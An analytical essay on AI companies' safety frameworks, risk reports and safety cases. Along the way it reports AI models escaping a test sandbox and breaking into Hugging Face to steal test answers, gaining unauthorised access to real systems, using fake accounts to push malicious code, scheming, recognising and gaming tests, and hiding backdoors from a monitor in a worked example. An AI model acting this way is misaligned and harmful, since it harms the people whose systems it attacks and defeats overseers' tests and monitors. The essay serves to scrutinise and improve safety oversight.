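Anthropic also makes claims about risk itself. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a numbered argument about misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. One claim is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low." Another is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

Risk ratings are outcome claims, and evidence can change them. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The rating covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions.

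But "low" is not a rate. One catastrophe in a thousand years and one in a million years could both be called low, so readers could agree with the claim and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the danger. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed this part of the report.)

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then calculated weighted averages. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

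Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only due to an unrealistic standard.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best provisions combined |
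|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks exist | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

An outcome claim would belong under Analysis, which has the lowest figure in the right-hand column. Every company scored below 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Stelling and colleagues want limits such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The companies mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead.

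Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some of their commitments weaker:

- In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.
- Google DeepMind had said that a model's safety case "will be updated" through further testing and changes to its threat models. The new version says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced a threshold that gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

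Stelling and colleagues point out that the companies may have changed their commitments because they learned that the earlier ones were badly designed, but they did not explain the changes. Without an explanation, an outsider can't tell whether the companies were learning or backsliding.

The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Companies also get credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. For example, a framework could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them much too high. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

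Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and 54% could substantially improve safety, if better frameworks are associated with lower risk. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured the relationship, just as nobody has measured whether more demanding software standards produce safer software.

### Anthropic: fewer promises and more claims about risk

Anthropic's framework has changed eight times since 2023, and two revisions in 2025 narrowed specific commitments. In March, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the same month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that theft by the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risks ASL-3 was meant to address.

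Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and pause if it could not. The new policy removes that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

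Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it says it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either condition holds, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information too.

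In return, the company now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

The rewrite moved the policy away from promises about conduct and towards assertions about risk. This is partly an improvement for readers, because a Risk Report contains claims that critics can challenge, whereas a promise to pause gives no information about current risk. But the old policy committed Anthropic to a definite action if it judged the risk unacceptable. Now Anthropic could publish a report that finds high risk and still go ahead, provided it explains why. If the risk from other companies' models plays a major role in its reasoning, its board and an independent trust must also approve.

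### OpenAI: from risk ratings to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI used to promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that this changed in April 2025 and that safety experts were split, with several praising the clearer risk categories. According to Axios's *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the new framework dropped the distinction between "low" and "medium" risk and focused on whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical". OpenAI presented the update as setting stronger requirements for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

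That phrase refers to a result, but OpenAI does not quantify it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. It defines severe harm fairly precisely, as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under the framework, the company will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". But the section on accepting risk gives no probability, and it describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment".

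OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework added language about outcomes but no measurable outcome claim. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been largely hypothetical when it wrote them.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

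In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its report treated the model as the company's first with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

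OpenAI answered that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". It also argued that the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found long-range autonomy. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that its report on the model had clarified the intended meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous.

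Even on OpenAI's reading, it is hard to tell whether the company kept its promise. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It had treated the model as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but it treated the lack of such evidence for autonomy as a reason to leave the safeguards out. A company may have good reasons to be more cautious about one danger than another, but it should say so in its framework before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

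A more serious dispute followed in July, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer directly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for argument.

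On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a larger training run that was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical.

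Here an if-then commitment seems to have changed what OpenAI did before the model reached the public. It is less clear whether OpenAI did all it had promised. It had promised to halt development, but it paused some of the work. Read literally, however, the promise ends once OpenAI has specified the standards its safeguards must meet, so OpenAI could satisfy it by writing a document. Readers can confirm that OpenAI announced a pause, but they would need internal records to know whether it continued any development that should have stopped.

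### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI has gone furthest towards measuring results in another area, its handling of ChatGPT users in mental or emotional distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who expressed suicidal intent to professional help. It also admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but did not say by how much.

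Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI gave figures for an updated GPT-5 model, including test scores compared with those of the previous version.

| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | Estimated fall in undesired replies in actual use | Desired replies in a difficult test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% before, 92% after |
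| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50% before, 97% after |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. For long conversations, the post reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult examples.

These figures are much more informative than a statement about training. Someone with access to the conversations could repeat the measurements and find them wrong. But for actual use, the post gives only the relative fall in undesired replies, not the rate. If 10% of replies used to fall short, a 65% reduction leaves 3.5%, and if 1% did, it leaves 0.35%. The test scores don't show the rate in actual use either, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for the tests.

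OpenAI also decided, with advice from clinicians, which replies count as desired. When clinicians rated replies independently, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That is reasonable for a difficult judgement, but it means a model could score well with one clinician and noticeably worse with another.

OpenAI's figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, and their largest omission is what happened to the users. They don't show how many users contacted a crisis line or a friend, or how many came to harm. They also leave out people who were in distress but gave no sign that OpenAI could detect. Collecting this information would require following users outside the chat, which would raise obvious privacy problems.

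### What the law makes checkable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework or about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. According to Stelling and colleagues, fines can reach $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

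The law therefore attaches legal consequences to a false claim that "we followed our framework", but the developer decides what the framework contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the approach "very light-touch", and Johnston calls the plan that companies must adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A company that writes "we may" is much less likely to violate its framework than one that writes "we will", so the law could encourage the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticise. BP benefited from similar vagueness when the court dismissed its broadest safety slogans as puffery.

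Two other states have similar laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex because the auditor could look at internal test results.

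In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so they have less freedom over its contents than developers in California do. The AI Act also allows fines for giving misleading information in response to regulators' requests.

None of the four sets a maximum rate of harm. The European code comes closest, because signatories must judge a model's risks acceptable before they go ahead, but each signatory defines what is acceptable. Incident reports may eventually be more useful for outcome claims, since they would let regulators count what went wrong.

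The law may not cover every document in which a developer makes safety commitments. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. OpenAI's legal document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the latter as including practices that go beyond legal requirements, so breaking that promise might have no legal consequences. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes a post in which Anthropic argues that the California law stops companies from abandoning transparency commitments "quietly". Companies can still openly abandon other commitments.

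### The case for making commitments

Despite all these weaknesses, asking developers only for evidence about outcomes would not be enough, mainly because for the worst risks that evidence would come too late. Estimating how often a model helps to cause an epidemic, for example, would mean waiting for epidemics to happen. A developer can decide beforehand, when it has less money at stake than just before a release, which test results would make it stop.

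Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, argued that they also let people prepare without first agreeing on how close the danger is. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the argument, someone who doubts that a model will ever help make a bioweapon can still agree on what to do if that happens. Companies can try out the rules voluntarily, and governments can later make the successful ones law.

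The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Such protection is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Companies can also act without a commitment. Nine months after Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

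A precise commitment at least makes it obvious when a company falls short. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It also said how it would judge success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October 2026. The comparison shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, but not how many remain.

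Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that its latest round had been three days late. The delay could be identified as a breach because the framework set a specific interval rather than promising to test "regularly". Anthropic said the delay had made the tests better and posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months.

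## Should an AI safety case rest on tests or on how the model was built?

An AI developer's main evidence that a model is safe is how the model did in tests and how the company trained it. Researchers sketching safety cases for AI have mostly relied on the tests. In 2026, three researchers at the University of York objected that other dangerous industries would not accept such a case.

### Outcomes or engineering decisions

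In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that a safety case "must ultimately be about outcomes", meaning it must show that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A case cannot conclude only that the design meets safety standards or that the developer used the latest testing techniques. If it shows that the developer followed its own safety framework, it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

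In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. Nobody could test that directly, because the formula for clean test hours would require about 30 million years without such an event. They therefore sketch an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause that much harm even if it tried. Experts help decide which abilities would be dangerous, and testers check that the model lacks them. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the tools people give the model. Once that margin runs out, the developer has to write a new case.

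*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that developers who take this approach call a model safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. The paper compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made certain decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. An AI developer should likewise have to justify its earlier decisions, such as which data to leave out of training or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

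They also argue that AI researchers are relying on the reputation of safety cases in other industries. Papers on AI safety cases point out that nuclear power and aviation use them, but those industries' success is no reason to expect the same from AI if AI developers do not adopt their methods. The reputation is also weaker than this suggests, since Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

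The two papers are partly about different things, since Buhl and colleagues say what a safety case should conclude and Feakins and colleagues say what evidence it should use. A case can make a top-level outcome claim and support it with facts about development. Buhl and colleagues allow for this. They include details of the training in their sketch and note that some safety cases begin before anyone has built the system.

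People still disagree about how strongly evidence from development can support a safety case, and the comparison with aircraft is less helpful here. Engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, then check the calculation by loading a wing until it breaks. Their design decisions are good evidence because they can predict the effects, whereas AI developers mostly learn what a training decision did by testing the model afterwards.

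### What the York case study adds

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety argument for an imaginary AI system. Its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is an outcome claim of the kind Buhl and colleagues ask for. Under that claim, the argument addresses two of the many things that could go wrong. The model might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

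They go through the weapons danger step by step:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data include relevant material. There is too much data to remove all of it.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse. This method is imperfect.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
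4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left. This includes a side effect of the second step, which can make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

This record shows what the developer tried, why it was not enough, and who accepted the remaining risk, none of which appears in test scores. But the four steps do not establish how much risk each measure removed, so a developer could complete them all and still have a dangerous model. The case study is a template, and some of its goals and evidence are still blank.

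Feakins and colleagues give one figure for deliberative alignment. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported that it cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Using the method was a development decision, but the evidence that it worked came from testing the model.

### Why "trained to refuse" is weaker than "designed to stop"

The infusion pump's overdose limiter has a line of code that compares the dose with the maximum. A reviewer can check the mechanism claim by reading that line before any patient uses the pump.

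A language model's developers choose the text it learns from, collect examples of good answers, and set up a scoring scheme that rewards it for, say, refusing to explain how to make nerve gas. An algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody writes the rule that the model ends up following, and nobody can reliably work it out from the numbers.

Many rules would score equally well. The model might refuse all requests for help with nerve gas, or only those that resemble the ones in its training. The second rule fails when someone asks in an unusual language or splits the request into innocent-looking parts. The developers wanted the first rule, but they could convey this to the model only through the examples and scores.

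"Trained to refuse" clearly supports only one of the three readings of "designed to", the claim about the developer's aim. It gives some reason to expect the model to refuse, but there is no mechanism linking the training to the refusals that a reviewer can inspect. Conventional software also does things its programmers did not intend, but a reviewer who finds the mistake can point to it in the code.

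A developer can make part of the system checkable by putting ordinary software around the model. For example, a reviewer could read the code and confirm that a program sends every answer through a classifier before the user sees it. Reading the code wouldn't show whether the classifier recognises every dangerous answer, because the classifier is a trained model too.

A model can depart from what its developer wants, as Anthropic found in 2026 when several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two problems with the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both traits in reports on earlier models, so knowing about them had not been enough to get rid of them.

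Checks on the training process have a similar weakness. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Training records are often more useful for raising doubts than for removing them. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* lists several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in its own report, including letting models' written reasoning affect their scores during training. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Tests of the finished model might never reveal this, so a safety case that left out the training history would be missing important evidence.

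### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 requests for help with a weapon and it refuses every one. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. If users sent a million such requests, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but people who want a weapon will look for requests unlike the ones tested.

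A developer can also miss failures that have already happened. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This second search is much better evidence than the first, though it depends on Claude recognising its own bad behaviour.

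Test conditions also matter. In those four incidents, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

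Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but this is not the rate at which Claude does such things for ordinary users. The task was to break into a network, and the testers had turned off the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's public models. Similarly, if the model had behaved perfectly in a sealed simulation, AISI would not have learned what it does with a real internet connection.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Ordinary software does this only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. A trained model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. The improvement is encouraging if it came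 from better training, but it is weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere if it came from awareness.

METR (2026) had raised this problem months earlier in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that such awareness might have weakened the alignment tests.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test and pass it too.

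### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report combines tests with facts about development. Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- So does experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, though less strongly.
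- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment tests make it unlikely.

Four reasons give more support than one, but they may not be independent. Anthropic believes its earlier models were well behaved partly because they did well in similar tests. If tests of this kind miss some bad behavior, the first and last reasons could fail together, as can two legs of a nuclear safety case that rely on the same test results.

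Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

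The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's outcome claim but doubted much of the argument for it. This is like a hospital that has had no overdoses because it stocks only very dilute morphine. The claim that its pumps are safe is true for now, but their dose limiters have never had to prevent an overdose, so nobody should rely on them when the hospital orders a stronger solution.

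The table shows the same thing with invented numbers. The risk is the chance that a model has dangerous goals, times the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, times the chance that the safeguards fail.

| Why the risk is low | Dangerous goals | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the next model's ability is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training and safeguards | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
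| Limited ability | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% | 5% |

The two rows justify the same claim today. After the next model arrives, the risk in the second row is a hundred times that in the first. Someone who knew only that the risk had been low could not have predicted this.

There are good reasons to expect models' abilities to rise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which weakens an inability argument even before a model becomes dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, about models that automate research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning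 threshold.

METR had been less satisfied with Anthropic's previous report on that subject, which put the risk at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which could still be true.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) made a similar distinction, judging most current language models to be fairly well aligned but remaining very worried about future ones.

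### Safety cases or risk reports?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that developers should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

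Whoever writes a safety case knows the conclusion before starting, and a company with a release date has an incentive to look for evidence that fits. A risk report, by contrast, can conclude that the risk is high. The ratings in Anthropic's reports have already risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible", while the August 2026 report rated it "low".

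Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because its authors gather evidence about risk throughout development. They accept Greenblatt's criticism of AI safety cases but not of safety cases in general. This is only partly convincing, because the Nimrod safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method, and its authors still assumed the aircraft was safe.

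*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) takes a position close to Greenblatt's. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Outside investigators, in Cotra's view, should therefore spend less effort checking structured safety cases and more producing evidence, and should publish enough of it for other scientists to judge the conclusions themselves.

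More evidence would help, but readers also need to know how it bears on the conclusion. Anthropic's Risk Report is useful here because it contains a structured argument with separate claims about ability, alignment and safeguards. This makes it easier for a reviewer to accept one claim and doubt the others. METR's objection would have been harder to state if the report had given only test results and a rating of "low."

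### A claim with both kinds of premise

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and worries that the agent might deliberately hide a backdoor, which is a secret way into a program. The company and all the numbers are invented. The outcome claim is:

> During the agent's first three months of use, the chance that it hides a backdoor in a released product is below 0.1%.

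| Premise | Kind | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The company checked that training did not reward hidden or harmful code, and earlier agents trained this way made no known attempts | Development | A starting judgement that there is a 10% chance this agent would ever try |
| The agent hid no backdoors in a large set of realistic tasks | Test | A reason to lower the 10% |
| The company kept those tasks out of the training data | Development | A reason to trust that test |
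| When testers told the agent to hide backdoors, a monitoring program caught all 150 | Test | 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 2% of attempts |
| No code can reach a product until the monitor has checked it | Mechanism | A reason to think the monitor's results apply to the product |
| The company will withdraw the agent the first time the monitor catches it | Commitment | A limit on how often the agent can try |

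If the company keeps its commitment, a backdoor can get through only if the monitor misses the agent's first attempt. The risk is therefore at most 2% of the chance that the agent ever tries.

With the development evidence alone, that chance is 10% and the risk is 0.2%, which is too high. With the tests alone, an assessor might start from 50%. If an agent that would plant backdoors passes the realistic tasks 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9% and the risk is 0.18%, which is still too high. With both kinds of evidence, the chance falls to about 1% and the risk to about 0.02%, so the claim holds.

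It fails again if the agent can recognise the tests. If an agent that would plant backdoors passes them 80% of the time, the chance that this agent would try is about 8%, and the risk is 0.16%. The company therefore has to argue that its test tasks look like real work. It also has to defend the 10%, because nobody knows how to calculate such a number from training records, just as nobody can calculate one from compliance with DO-178C.

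If the company switched to a more capable agent, it would need to recheck the 2% first. The 150 trials measured how well the current agent hides backdoors when it is trying, and they would be misleading if it had held back. The new agent might hide backdoors well enough to fool the same monitor, so the company would have to rerun the trials before making the same claim.
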